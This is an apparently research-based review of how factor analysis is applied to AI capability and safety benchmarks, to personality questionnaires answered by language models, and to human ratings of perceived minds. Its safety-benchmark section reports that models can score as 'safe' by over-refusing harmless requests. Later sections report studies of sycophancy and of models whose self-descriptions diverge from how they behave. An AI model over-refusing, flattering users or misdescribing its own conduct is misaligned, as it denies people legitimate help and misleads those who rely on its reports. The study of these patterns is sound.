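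The people who build benchmarks also select which tasks to include. Epoch AI suspects that a new benchmark attracts more attention when the best models do badly on it. In a contingent world, this would favor tasks that developers have neglected, and the attention would then encourage developers to work on them. A benchmark could therefore start out unrelated to the general factor and become correlated with it later. But a rising correlation would not distinguish a contingent world from a deep one, where a new benchmark's correlations could also rise because nearly all models score close to zero at first and their scores spread out only as they improve.

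Benchmark builders can also favor tests that agree with existing ones. Haznitrama and colleagues treat their new tests' correlation of 0.86 with standard benchmarks as validation. That is a reasonable check on whether a test measures anything useful, but if builders routinely dropped tests that failed it, the remaining benchmarks would show a general factor whether or not one existed across a wider range of tests. Still, some benchmarks don't follow the overall trend closely. Epoch AI reports that individual benchmarks have a median correlation of 0.90 with its capabilities index, but the lowest is 0.46, even though the index is calculated from these same benchmarks.

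Epoch AI proposes testing models on something unusual that is absent from their training data, and checking whether the scores follow the general component. Outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual for a model. The test also needs enough models. Suppose the correlation would be 0.6 in a deep world and 0 in a contingent one. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.89, which does not rule out 0. About 20 independent models would give an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6. The neuropsychological tests, with ten models, are a small first attempt at such a study. Their overall average follows the general trend, but scores on the image puzzles do not.

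### Safety benchmarks give a different picture

Capability benchmarks mostly rank models in a similar order, but safety benchmarks often do not. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared the two kinds using the same 53 models, so the choice of models cannot explain the contrast. They started with 56 benchmarks, grouped them by the concept each was supposed to measure, and excluded eight because their scores were too uniform or unreliable.

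A reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark generally correlated as strongly as two reasoning benchmarks did. Pairs of safety benchmarks for the same concept, such as bias or refusal, often had correlations near or below zero. The findings held when the researchers separately analyzed models released before October 2024 and later ones. They did not count factors, but their study is the best evidence that changing the benchmarks can change the structure when the models stay the same.

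They also tried to predict individual answers on pairs of benchmarks, using either one shared ability or a separate ability for each benchmark. They measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using separate abilities improved accuracy by 0.012 when both benchmarks tested the same capability and by 0.032 when both tested the same safety concept. The improvement was largest, at 0.062, when one benchmark tested refusal of harmful requests and the other tested *over-refusal*, which means refusing harmless requests that look harmful. AI models that did well on one of these tended to do badly on the other, and this kind of statistical model cannot represent that pattern with a single shared ability.

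The same opposition defines the main factor found by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. They used item response theory to estimate each model's ability on each of eight benchmarks, then factor-analyzed those estimates. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests, are between −0.77 and −0.67. Including OR-Bench-Hard shows that a model can score high on the factor behind these correlations just by refusing more of everything. Without it, a researcher could easily have named the factor "safety" and taken high scores to be good. Adding one benchmark can therefore change the meaning of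 a factor without changing the number of factors.

Refusing more raises scores on some of the eight benchmarks but lowers them on OR-Bench-Hard, so the effects partly cancel in a simple average. A model ranking estimated from 25 random questions correlated at 0.65 with the ranking on the full average. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raised the correlation to 0.82. The reversed average is easier to measure, but it isn't a better definition of safety because it rewards refusing harmless requests.

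The other two factors have less support because each rests mainly on two benchmarks. For truthfulness, these are TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and Do-Not-Answer, which contains requests for harmful information. The two benchmarks correlate at 0.52. The truthfulness factor is nearly uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01). TruthfulQA loaded 1.03 on Burnell and colleagues' reasoning factor, so the truthfulness factor could partly reflect capability. The safety battery has no reasoning benchmarks to test this.

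AdvBench and Health-ORSC correlate at 0.58 and define the contextual-harm factor. The name is an odd fit because AdvBench consists of direct harmful requests. These are also the only two of the eight benchmarks whose scoring relies on matching strings of text, such as phrases typical of a refusal, so the factor could reflect the scoring method. Desai and colleagues found this kind of effect among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, where sharing a scoring format predicted a higher correlation about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did. A better test of the contextual-harm factor would be to score all eight benchmarks the same way and see whether these two still group together.

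### Why BBQ and WMDP side with reasoning

Ai2 fitted a multidimensional version of item response theory to more than 34,000 questions, without telling the program which benchmarks were about safety. Two dominant dimensions emerged, and reappeared when Ai2 repeated the analysis: general reasoning and safety. Six benchmarks about harmful requests and attempts to get around a model's safeguards correlate with the safety dimension at between 0.84 and 0.91. (Ai2's table gives these as negative numbers, but the direction of a dimension is arbitrary.)

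This does not contradict the three factors found by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, because the two batteries share only HarmBench. Ai2 included no equivalent of TruthfulQA or Do-Not-Answer, so it was unlikely to find a truthfulness dimension. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no reasoning benchmarks, so they could not find a reasoning dimension. Ai2's safety dimension is probably close to refusal strictness, since most of the benchmarks behind it test refusal. Ai2 warns that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. All the models in its study date from March 2025 or earlier.

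BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, correlates at 0.85 with Ai2's reasoning dimension and hardly at all with safety. Desai and colleagues illustrate why with a question in which Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly.

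Other studies with different models and batteries support this explanation. BBQ loaded 1.01 on the reasoning factor of Burnell and colleagues. Desai and colleagues tested the idea directly and found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ also loaded 0.73 on Maimon and colleagues' factor for short inferences and bias, together with tests of whether one sentence follows from another. These results are unlikely to all come from one peculiar set of models. But the researchers could link BBQ to reasoning only because their batteries included tests of reasoning or inference for it to correlate with.

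WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into a computer system, and models score better when they fail to provide it. Its correlation with Ai2's reasoning dimension is −0.89, so models that reason better tend to get worse safety scores. If WMDP rewarded correct answers instead, the correlation would be 0.89, and it would look like an ordinary capability test. Whether all the benchmarks in a mixed battery correlate positively (a "positive manifold") can therefore depend on which answers their builders decide to reward.

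Questions within a single benchmark can also differ in what they measure. Ai2 found that HarmBench's requests for copyrighted material, such as song lyrics, were much less related to safety than its other questions. In WildJailbreak, which mixes harmful and harmless prompts, the harmless ones were more closely associated with reasoning. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of HarmBench, found that one factor could not account for the answers to that benchmark, but did not establish what the additional dimensions were. A study that enters HarmBench as a single score averages over these differences, so its factor analysis cannot recover them.

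## What personality questionnaires find in language models

Respondents to a personality questionnaire rate how well statements such as "I worry about things" describe them, and researchers add up the ratings into trait scores. When a language model fills one in, researchers have to decide what counts as a respondent.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, counted each of 56 models as one respondent. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, got many respondents from each model by having it answer as the people described in short biographies, with lines such as "I like to remodel homes". Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, gave each of three models the same questionnaires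 about 400 times and counted every set of answers as a respondent.

These choices put different variance into the table. For one statement, the answer of model $m$ as persona $p$ on attempt $s$ is

$$x_{mps} = \mu + a_m + c_{mp} + e_{mps},$$

where $\mu$ is the average answer, $a_m$ is the model's usual distance from that average, $c_{mp}$ is the effect of the persona on that model, and $e_{mps}$ is chance. A table of different models mostly contains differences in $a$. In a table of one model's personas, $a$ is the same in every row, so the rows differ in $c$. Repeated attempts by one model without personas differ only in $e$.

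The correlations between statements can differ among these tables. Suppose developers who make their models lively also make them tidy, while every model portrays lively characters as messy. Liveliness and tidiness then correlate positively across models and negatively across the personas of any one model. If the researcher asks each question in a separate conversation, chance differences between repeated attempts are uncorrelated and give no factors.

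Chance differences can also be too small to analyze. A setting called *temperature* controls how randomly a model chooses its words. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) tried three temperatures with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and most questions still got the same answer every time.

Researchers can also create respondents by altering the model. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 73 to 89 versions of each of three base models, prompted or trained towards particular traits. Three factors appeared in all three base models, with congruence coefficients of at least 0.92; the 95th percentile for random data was 0.58. However, two of the base models are versions of the same 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the factors describe which traits change together under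 these interventions, not how ordinary models differ.

### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

Someone who agrees with "I am extraverted" should disagree with "I am introverted". Researchers flip the answers to reversed items like the second one before adding up the scores, so a 5 on a five-point scale becomes a 1. The table below shows four invented models.

| Model | "I am extraverted" | "I am introverted" | Extraversion from first item | Extraversion from second item | Average |
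|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Model A ranks as the most extraverted of the four on the first item and the least extraverted on the second. Only model D answers the two items consistently. Sühr and colleagues define *agree bias* as the average score on the ordinary items minus the average flipped score on the reversed items. This gives 4 for model A, −2 for model C and 0 for model D.

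Sühr and colleagues used a 50-item Big Five questionnaire and measured an agree bias of 0.6 for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The average among more than a million people was close to zero, and GPT-4's bias was higher than that of 89% of people.

A questionnaire with only positively worded items would hide this bias and look more reliable. Suppose differences in the trait account for 0.1 of the variance in each answer, differences in the tendency to agree for 0.5, and noise for 0.4. Two positively worded items then correlate at 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. A positively worded item and a reversed item whose score has been flipped correlate at 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, because agreeing raises one score and lowers the other. Ten positively worded items have a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94, while five of each kind have an alpha of 0.32. A researcher who drops the reversed items to improve reliability would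 get a scale on which five sixths of the shared variance is a tendency to agree.

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire with nearly balanced wording and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. For each trait, they correlated respondents' average answers to ordinary items with their average answers to reversed items, before reverse-scoring the latter. A trait makes this correlation negative, while a response bias makes it positive. The correlations were between −0.69 and −0.82 for people and between 0.61 and 0.81 for models. The bias accounts for a share $(1+\rho)/2$ of the systematic variance, where $\rho$ is the correlation. That share is 81% to 90% for models and 9% to 16% for people.

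The researchers then added 24 measures of risk preference, some of them behavioral tasks. Across all 29 measures, those with a larger share of reversed items had a lower average correlation between items, with a correlation of −0.95 between the two. Alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96 on measures with few or no reversed items, and fell to −0.52 on one balanced task. Among people, the share of reversed items correlated with consistency at only −0.41.

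Some of the models Meyer and colleagues tested leaned towards disagreeing, so "agreement bias" is not quite the right name for what they found. This variation might help explain earlier mixed results. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a previous study that found no consistent pattern but used only 176 questions. The use of words like "not" in reversed items does not seem to cause the bias, since removing items with negations barely changed the correlations.

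The figure of 81% to 90% describes differences among these 56 models, most of which were open-weight with at most 70 billion parameters. Five gave the same answer to every item, but the correlations stayed positive when these five were excluded. The ten proprietary models were less biased, and on agreeableness and conscientiousness their bias matched that of the median person. The trait might therefore account for a larger share in a table of only the most capable models, but ten models are too few to estimate that share well.

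### Why studies with personas reached opposite conclusions

Serapio-García and colleagues used the same 300-item questionnaire and reached a much more favorable conclusion. The peer-reviewed version of their work, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They combined 50 biographies with five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of presenting the answer scale, and tested each of 18 models on all 1,250 combinations.

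For GPT-4o and for Flan-PaLM 540B, a Google model, scores for the same trait on the 300-item questionnaire and a shorter 44-item one correlated at 0.90 on average. For three base versions of Llama 2, which had no instruction tuning, the correlations were about zero. The larger tuned models' scores were also related to scores on other questionnaires much as people's are. For example, more agreeable personas reported less aggression.

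This result differs from Meyer and colleagues' largely because the rows of data differ. A bias towards agreeing mostly cancels out in a balanced questionnaire, so reliable scores there require some trait variance, which the biographies can supply. Given a biography, a large tuned model portrays a character whose answers fit together. Meyer and colleagues gave the models no biographies and asked how the models themselves differed. A model could portray assigned characters consistently and still have no distinctive personality of its own.

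This explanation does not account for the results of Sühr and colleagues, who also used the earlier study's personas. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answer a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as 100 different personas. None of the models' answers produced five factors that matched the five traits.

The two studies disagree less about the data than about what they require the data to show. Sühr and colleagues also found high reliability, with an alpha of at least 0.90 for GPT-4. But alpha is calculated separately for each trait's items, so it doesn't measure whether the five traits are distinct. The validity figures of Serapio-García and colleagues are more informative because they report how much higher the correlation for the same trait was than the correlations for different traits, ignoring sign. For GPT-4o, the correlations were 0.90 for the same trait and, by subtraction, 0.42 for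 different traits. For GPT-3.5, they were 0.84 and 0.56. Traits that overlap this much are unlikely to form five clearly separate factors.

Sühr and colleagues also tested how well the intended structure fitted the answers, using an index on which 1 is a perfect fit and 0.95 is the usual minimum. With one factor per trait, the index averaged 0.78 for GPT-4's personas when earlier questions stayed in the conversation, almost the same as the 0.79 for people. Dividing each trait into its three intended subscales raised the figure for people to 0.90 but lowered GPT-4's to 0.55.

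Both studies have less data than they appear to. One has a table of 100 rows and 60 columns, which gives imprecise loadings. The other's 1,250 rows come from 50 biographies, each repeated with 25 combinations of wording. If the biography accounts for 80% of the variance in a score, those rows are equivalent to about 76 independent ones by the earlier formula for fine-tuned models. The same wordings appeared in both questionnaires, so their effects could have raised the correlations between the two.

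*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* uses real people's answers as personas. These people had filled in all seven of the study's questionnaires, so researchers can more closely compare the correlations among the model's answers with those among the people's own. A good match would show that the model has learned how human traits go together, but not that it has those traits.

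Peereboom and colleagues' negative result needs yet another interpretation. They used a 60-item questionnaire for the six HEXACO traits and a 42-item questionnaire on dark traits such as sadistic cruelty, and varied the temperature at random between 0 and 1. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made factor analysis impossible. In the HEXACO answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reversed items, as would happen if the models' tendency to agree varied from one attempt to the next.

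Failing to find the six HEXACO factors in a model's answers is weak evidence that the model lacks stable traits. A person who took the same questionnaire 400 times in a day would probably not produce those factors either, because their traits would hardly change between attempts. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes a model resembles a population of people rather than an individual.

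Their results are better evidence against taking average scores at face value. GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, but its scores on all four dark traits correlated positively with its scores on honesty-humility, at about 0.4. In people, these correlations were negative, between −0.33 and −0.57. The dark-trait answers also failed a standard check of whether they shared enough variance for factor analysis.

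### One dimension across 45 questionnaires

When each row of the data is a different model, questionnaires on many subjects can measure much the same thing. Plisiecki and colleagues reduced each of their 45 questionnaires to one score per model and found that the first principal component of those scores explained 47.1% of their variance. It correlated above 0.5 in absolute value with 32 of the questionnaires, including ones on empathy, mindfulness and the need for certainty. Reducing each questionnaire to one score had already removed its other dimensions, so the 47.1% applies to the summary scores and not to all the answers.

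Items about emotional overwhelm and friendship at work correlated positively with the component, while items about impulsivity and loneliness correlated negatively. If a general tendency to agree had produced the component, nearly all the items would have correlated with it in the same direction.

To find out what the items had in common, three psychology students rated 300 of them without seeing the models' answers. Statements about inner life tended to correlate positively with the component, and socially desirable statements negatively. Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that the component partly reflects how readily a model attributes experiences to itself. The six properties the students rated explained only 22.1% of the variation in how items related to the component.

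The researchers also asked the models to answer as a typical human, which reduced disagreement between models on some items. They then scored each model's original answers to those items, giving more weight to items with larger reductions. These scores correlated at 0.86 with the component, so much of the dimension concerns questions on which models differ when they aren't told whom to answer as. Human questionnaires contain many statements about feelings and bodily sensations, and the dimension would be less likely to appear in a battery without them.

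The component also does not simply separate developers. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.34, a gap of nearly two thirds of the full range (−10.34 to 8.05). The choice of which model represents each developer could therefore change the results considerably.

### Questions written for machines

Human questionnaires leave out many ways in which machines differ. In 2020, Sarah Völkel and colleagues made an early attempt to fix this by applying the lexical approach to speech assistants such as Alexa. They collected 349 adjectives from surveys, laboratory sessions and online reviews, and had 744 people rate assistants on them. The Big Five did not describe the ratings well, so the researchers proposed ten dimensions instead. These included "dysfunctional" and "artificial", which a list of words for human personality would be unlikely to produce.

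Researchers have since built similar word lists for the values of language models. ValueLex, a 2024 project by Pablo Biedma and colleagues, drew value words from more than 30 models and found three main dimensions: competence, character and integrity. In 2025, Haoran Ye and colleagues used what they call a generative psycho-lexical approach to extract value words from text that models had written, and found five dimensions, including rule-following and risk-taking. The two projects used different words, models and methods, so their counts of dimensions are not comparable, just as counts of capabilities from different benchmark batteries are not.

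Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items on 12 topics from research on AI safety and evaluation. The items concern behavior specific to language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Twenty-five models answered each item 30 times. Contreras ran a factor analysis on 240 of the items, all direct statements, and kept five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. None had a statistically reliable correlation with a Big Five trait.

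Contreras chose five factors after comparing solutions with five to nine, so the comparison could not have favored fewer. Parallel analysis suggested 19, but Contreras regards many of these as small artifacts of method. The final questionnaire kept only the 100 statements that each loaded clearly on one factor, so it has the same drawback for later studies as Norman's 20 scales for the Big Five.

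The factors from the first 15 rounds of answers matched those from the last 15, with congruence coefficients of at least 0.957. But both halves used the same models and the same statements, so the match mainly shows that the models answered consistently. Leaving out one developer at a time is a harder test. Most of the structure remained, except that the congruence of the verbosity factor fell to 0.611 without OpenAI's four models.

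Changing the format of the questions had a much larger effect. Besides the direct statements, Contreras had written 60 short scenarios on the same 12 topics, each with four possible responses. The models' scores on the scenarios were unrelated to their scores on the direct statements, with an average correlation of −0.07. Two sets of items on the same topic can therefore measure different things, even when both are written for machines.

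### How a list of roles shapes the "assistant" direction

Researchers can study personas without a questionnaire by analyzing a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) did this with three open-weight models. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, worked with Claude Sonnet 4 to draw up 275 roles, from "consultant" and "teenager" to "ghost" and "hive". Each model answered 240 questions under five different prompts for each role. The researchers averaged the activations over each role's answers and ran a principal component analysis on the averages. In this analysis, the roles are the entities and the activations take the place of questionnaire items.

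In all three models, the first component ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewers and consultants. Each model's ordinary assistant persona was close to the reviewer and consultant end. The roles' positions on this component correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. The second component was similar in only two of the models, and the third varied more.

All three models played the same roles, however, so we cannot tell from their agreement what would happen with other roles. Suppose theatrical and professional roles are 4 units apart along one direction, with no variation within either group, while all the roles have a variance of 3 along an unrelated direction. If half the roles are theatrical, the difference between the groups adds a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 4² = 4, and this direction is the first component. If only a tenth are theatrical, it adds 0.1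 × 0.9 × 4² = 1.44, and the other direction comes first, even though the model is the same.

Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits in place of the roles. The first component again had assistant-like traits such as "methodical" and "calm" at one end, with "flippant" and "bitter" at the other. The result is therefore less likely to depend on a few fantastical characters, but both lists may still have contained an unusually large number of contrasts with a helpful assistant.

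For their main experiments, the researchers defined the assistant direction as the average activation of the ordinary assistant minus the average over the fully played roles, without using principal components. They recommend this definition for other models because the first principal component may not be the assistant direction in those models. The average over roles still depends on which roles are on the list, but the direction no longer has to explain more variance than any other.

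Pushing the activations away from the assistant end made the models more willing to take on other identities. This is good evidence that the direction affects behavior, regardless of which list of personas the researchers used to find it. But whether it is the main way a model's personas differ depends on which personas are in the list.

### Whether the answers predict behavior

If questionnaire scores measure a model's traits, they should help predict what the model does. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 tuned models' answers to human questionnaires with their behavior in tasks on risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (changing an answer to match the user's opinion). About 24% of the relations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50%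 by chance.

The Big Five may be too broad for this test, since they predict specific behaviors only weakly even in people. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 11 models, also asked about the exact behavior in each task, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game. The study varied the temperature, random seed and system prompt, and correlated answers with behavior within each model. The correlations below use the answers to the specific questions.

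| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The best Big Five trait for each of these tasks reached only 0.06 or 0.07 in the same conversation. More specific questions clearly helped, but part of the improvement came from keeping the questionnaire in the prompt, since a model that has just answered questions about resisting pressure may behave accordingly. For sycophancy, the answers were fairly stable whether the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation or separate ones (a correlation of 0.59), but the behavior was not (−0.02). Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive relation overall between answers and behavior when the conversations were separate.

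These are correlations within models, so they cannot show whether a model that describes itself as more cautious than other models really is more cautious. To test this, Contreras collected 2,500 responses from the 25 models to everyday requests and had 151 people rate a sample of 300. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

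Unreliable ratings do not fully explain the weak correlations between self-reports and ratings. Given how consistent the raters were, the correlations could have reached 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the factor. Raters were most consistent about guardedness, yet self-reported guardedness correlated at −0.14 with their ratings. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as much less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but with 25 models its confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70.

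Telling a model what personality to have can change both its questionnaire answers and its behavior. Serapio-García and colleagues found that prompts describing a personality changed both trait scores and the social media posts that models wrote. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) extends this approach to tests of capability and safety. But such prompts do not change every behavior that the trait would predict in a person. When Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but sycophancy hardly changed.

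Who judges the behavior can also affect the result. Contreras also had three language models rate the responses. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with their ratings but at only 0.18 with the human ratings, even though the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.59. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras did not correct for testing several factors. If the difference holds up, a questionnaire could seem valid when AI models judge the responses but predict little of what people notice in them.

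## Why studies of perceived minds found one, two or three dimensions

Ratings of mental capacities describe what people believe about minds, whether or not those beliefs are true. Gray and colleagues found two dimensions in such ratings in 2007, and later studies have found one, two, three or five. The studies differed in which entities and mental capacities they used, what each respondent compared, and whether the researchers averaged over respondents before calculating correlations.

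### Experience and agency

The 2007 study used 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people. Each survey covered one of 18 mental capacities or one of six other judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more, so each capacity had about 100 surveys. Seven of the 13 characters were living humans: a fetus, an infant, a girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state and the respondent. The others were a dead woman, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, God and the robot Kismet.

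Two components had eigenvalues above 1. After rotation, hunger (0.97), fear (0.93) and pain (0.89) loaded highest on *experience*, and self-control (0.97), morality (0.93) and memory (0.91) loaded highest on *agency*. Respondents saw God as having a lot of agency but little experience.

Gray and colleagues' figures of 88% of the variance for experience and 8% for agency describe the components before rotation. After rotation, each factor accounts for about 48%, based on averaging the squared loadings in their supplement. The component with 88% is better described as a general dimension from less mind to more mind, since characters that scored high on one capacity mostly scored high on the rest. Many capacities also load about equally on both rotated factors. For example, consciousness loads 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency.

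The loadings imply that the 18 capacities correlate at 0.87 on average. The evidence for a second dimension is therefore a few lower correlations, mostly between hunger or fear and the clearest agency items. Hunger correlates with self-control at about 0.32, and with memory and morality at just under 0.5. Each correlation is calculated across only 13 characters. If the characters are treated as a sample, the 95% confidence interval for 0.32 runs from −0.28 to 0.74.

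The best evidence for keeping the second dimension is that agency and experience predicted different judgments about the characters. Ratings of how much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. Ratings of how painful it would be to harm the character correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. A single dimension could not predict both judgments well. But these correlations rest on the same 13 characters, so they do not show that the pattern would hold for others.

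The characters' descriptions could also have influenced the ratings. Respondents read that Charlie the dog was a "beloved member of the Graham family" and that Kismet could perceive social signals and respond to them. Weisman and colleagues repeated the study in the United States with 248 new respondents and only brief labels, such as "green frog". They again found experience and agency, but pride, embarrassment, personality and rage, which had loaded on both factors in the original study, moved from experience to agency. Their two dimensions explained nearly equal shares of the variance (42% and 39%), which they contrast with 88% and 8% in the original, but most of that difference comes from comparing rotated with unrotated figures.

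### Comparing capacities instead of characters

Weisman and colleagues replicated experience and agency but doubted that the two dimensions describe how people think about mental life, because each respondent in the original study had considered only one capacity. One group could rank characters by their capacity for joy much as another group ranks them by their capacity for pain, without anyone considering joy and pain closely related. In *Varieties of experience*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2016) had also objected that 13 characters were too few for an analysis of 18 capacities.

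In their own studies, each person rated many capacities of one or two entities. In the first, 405 people rated either a beetle or a robot on 40 capacities, from 0 ("not at all capable") to 6 ("highly capable"). The researchers chose these two because people disagree about what beetles and robots can do, whereas nearly everyone would give a human adult high ratings on everything. A second study repeated this with 406 people, and in a third, 400 people rated the beetle and the robot side by side. In the fourth, 431 people each rated one of 21 entities, from a stapler to a human adult.

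All four studies produced three factors, which the researchers called body, heart and mind. In the first study, hunger and pain loaded highest on body, embarrassment and pride on heart, and remembering and recognizing someone on mind. Each factor combined parts of experience and agency. Emotions such as guilt shared a factor with telling right from wrong, and seeing and hearing shared one with working toward a goal.

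The choice between these descriptions affects what one concludes about robots. In the original study, people rated Kismet low on experience and moderate on agency. But the 18 capacities did not include seeing, hearing or sensing temperature, and people in the later studies readily attributed some of these to robots. They mostly denied that robots have free will or can tell right from wrong, though one might expect both of an entity with agency.

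To test whether the longer list of capacities explained the third factor, Weisman and colleagues had 549 people each compare the original 13 characters on one of the 40 capacities. They again found two dimensions, close to experience and agency. The longer list was therefore not enough to produce body, heart and mind, and they concluded that the main cause of the difference was what respondents compared.

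The experiment does not establish that conclusion, because it restored two features of the original method at once. Respondents compared characters rather than capacities, and the researchers averaged their answers before calculating correlations, so each row of data was a character. In the studies that found three factors, each row was one person's ratings, so the correlations also reflected disagreements between people about the same entity.

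Averaging alone can greatly change correlations. Suppose the true average ratings of hunger and pride have a variance of 2 across entities and correlate at 0.9. Suppose also that individual people's ratings of each entity vary around those averages with a variance of 2, and that someone who rates an entity unusually high on hunger is no more likely to rate it unusually high on pride. Individual ratings then correlate at (0.9 × 2)/(2 + 2) = 0.45, while averages over 100 people correlate at 1.8/2.02 = 0.89. A factor that separates hunger from pride could therefore appear in the individual ratings and nearly vanish from the averages, even if everyone had done the same task.

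A reanalysis of Weisman and colleagues' fourth study could distinguish between the two explanations. In that study, people rated 21 entities, considering many capacities together. If the entities' average ratings gave only two dimensions, averaging would be enough to explain the difference. If they gave three, the comparison respondents made would be the more likely cause. Weisman and colleagues do not report this analysis, but their data are public.

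Another study suggests that comparing characters is not necessary for finding experience and agency. Willard and McNamara (2019), in *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, asked 388 Canadian students and American adults to rate "most people" on 18 capacities adapted from the 2007 list. Although each row of data was one participant's ratings of a single kind of entity, the analysis gave two factors that largely matched experience and agency. The short list of capacities may be why no third factor appeared. Weisman and colleagues showed that 40 capacities can give two dimensions, but they did not show that 18 would have given three with their own method.

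### How the beetle and the robot shaped the factors

The first two studies pooled ratings of a beetle with ratings of a robot, so differences between the two entities contributed to the correlations. Respondents thought that a beetle can get hungry and a robot can't, and that a robot is better at doing computations, so "doing computations" loaded −0.73 on the body factor in the first study. A factor like this could appear even if everyone who rated the same entity agreed.

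Weisman and colleagues originally planned to analyze the beetle and the robot separately, but later decided this was a mistake because a separate analysis can detect only what people disagree about within one entity. When they ran the separate analyses anyway, the most reliable result was a division between emotions and perception. The evidence for a separate body factor in these two studies therefore depends more on pooling the beetle with the robot than the evidence for the other two factors does.

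The fourth study is a better test because it covered many kinds of entity. It still found three factors, including a body factor, but some capacities now loaded mainly on a different one. "Doing computations" loaded mainly on heart (0.51), probably because adults scored high on it as well as on moral and social capacities. Joy, happiness and love moved from heart to body. Joy, for example, loaded 0.53 on body and 0.68 on heart in the first study, but 0.72 on body and 0.51 on heart in the fourth. The heart factor was now less about emotions in general and more about morality and self-conscious emotions such as guilt.

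### What more moral and perceptual items add

In *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, Malle (2019) also found three dimensions, but started from a different criticism of the 2007 study. The 2007 study had no items on perception and only one on morality, and its agency factor combined capacities as different as memory and self-control. In Malle's first study, 148 students each rated one of 16 entities, including a city council and a large company, on 28 capacities, four of them related to perception and four to morality.

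Parallel analysis supported three components. The one Malle calls *affect* resembles experience and includes hunger, pain and joy. Agency split into *moral and mental regulation* (values, obligations, deliberating and choosing) and *reality interaction* (perceiving, knowing, remembering and communicating). These two correlated at 0.42 when Malle allowed the components to correlate. The split resembles the one between vocabulary and grammar in the earlier worked example. However, Malle's method differed from that of the 2007 study, as did the items. Each of Malle's respondents rated only one entity and supplied one row of data.

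In a second study, 415 people rated an adult, a two-year-old, a cat or a home-care robot on 54 capacities, nearly twice as many as before. The Kaiser rule gave five components and parallel analysis gave three, which had much the same content as the earlier three. The three dimensions therefore do not seem to depend on one particular list of capacities.

Malle's last study is weaker evidence for the same structure because Malle drew its 42 capacities from items used in earlier studies and preferred those that had repeatedly loaded on only one component. Norman chose 20 scales for the Big Five in much the same way.

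The last study also varied the question. Of its respondents, 304 said which capacities an adult, a child or a robot *has*, and 159 said which capacities they would *want* a robot to have. The first group's answers gave the usual three components. For the second group, the Kaiser rule suggested eight components, a plot of the eigenvalues suggested six, and parallel analysis suggested three. Malle found the three hard to interpret and chose five, which split affect into positive and negative feelings and separated moral capacities from understanding other people.

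This division of feelings makes sense. Someone who thinks a robot can have feelings may expect both gratitude and anger, but might want only gratitude in a robot that looks after children. The evidence for exactly five dimensions is weak, though, because Malle chose that number for ease of interpretation after the retention rules gave different numbers.

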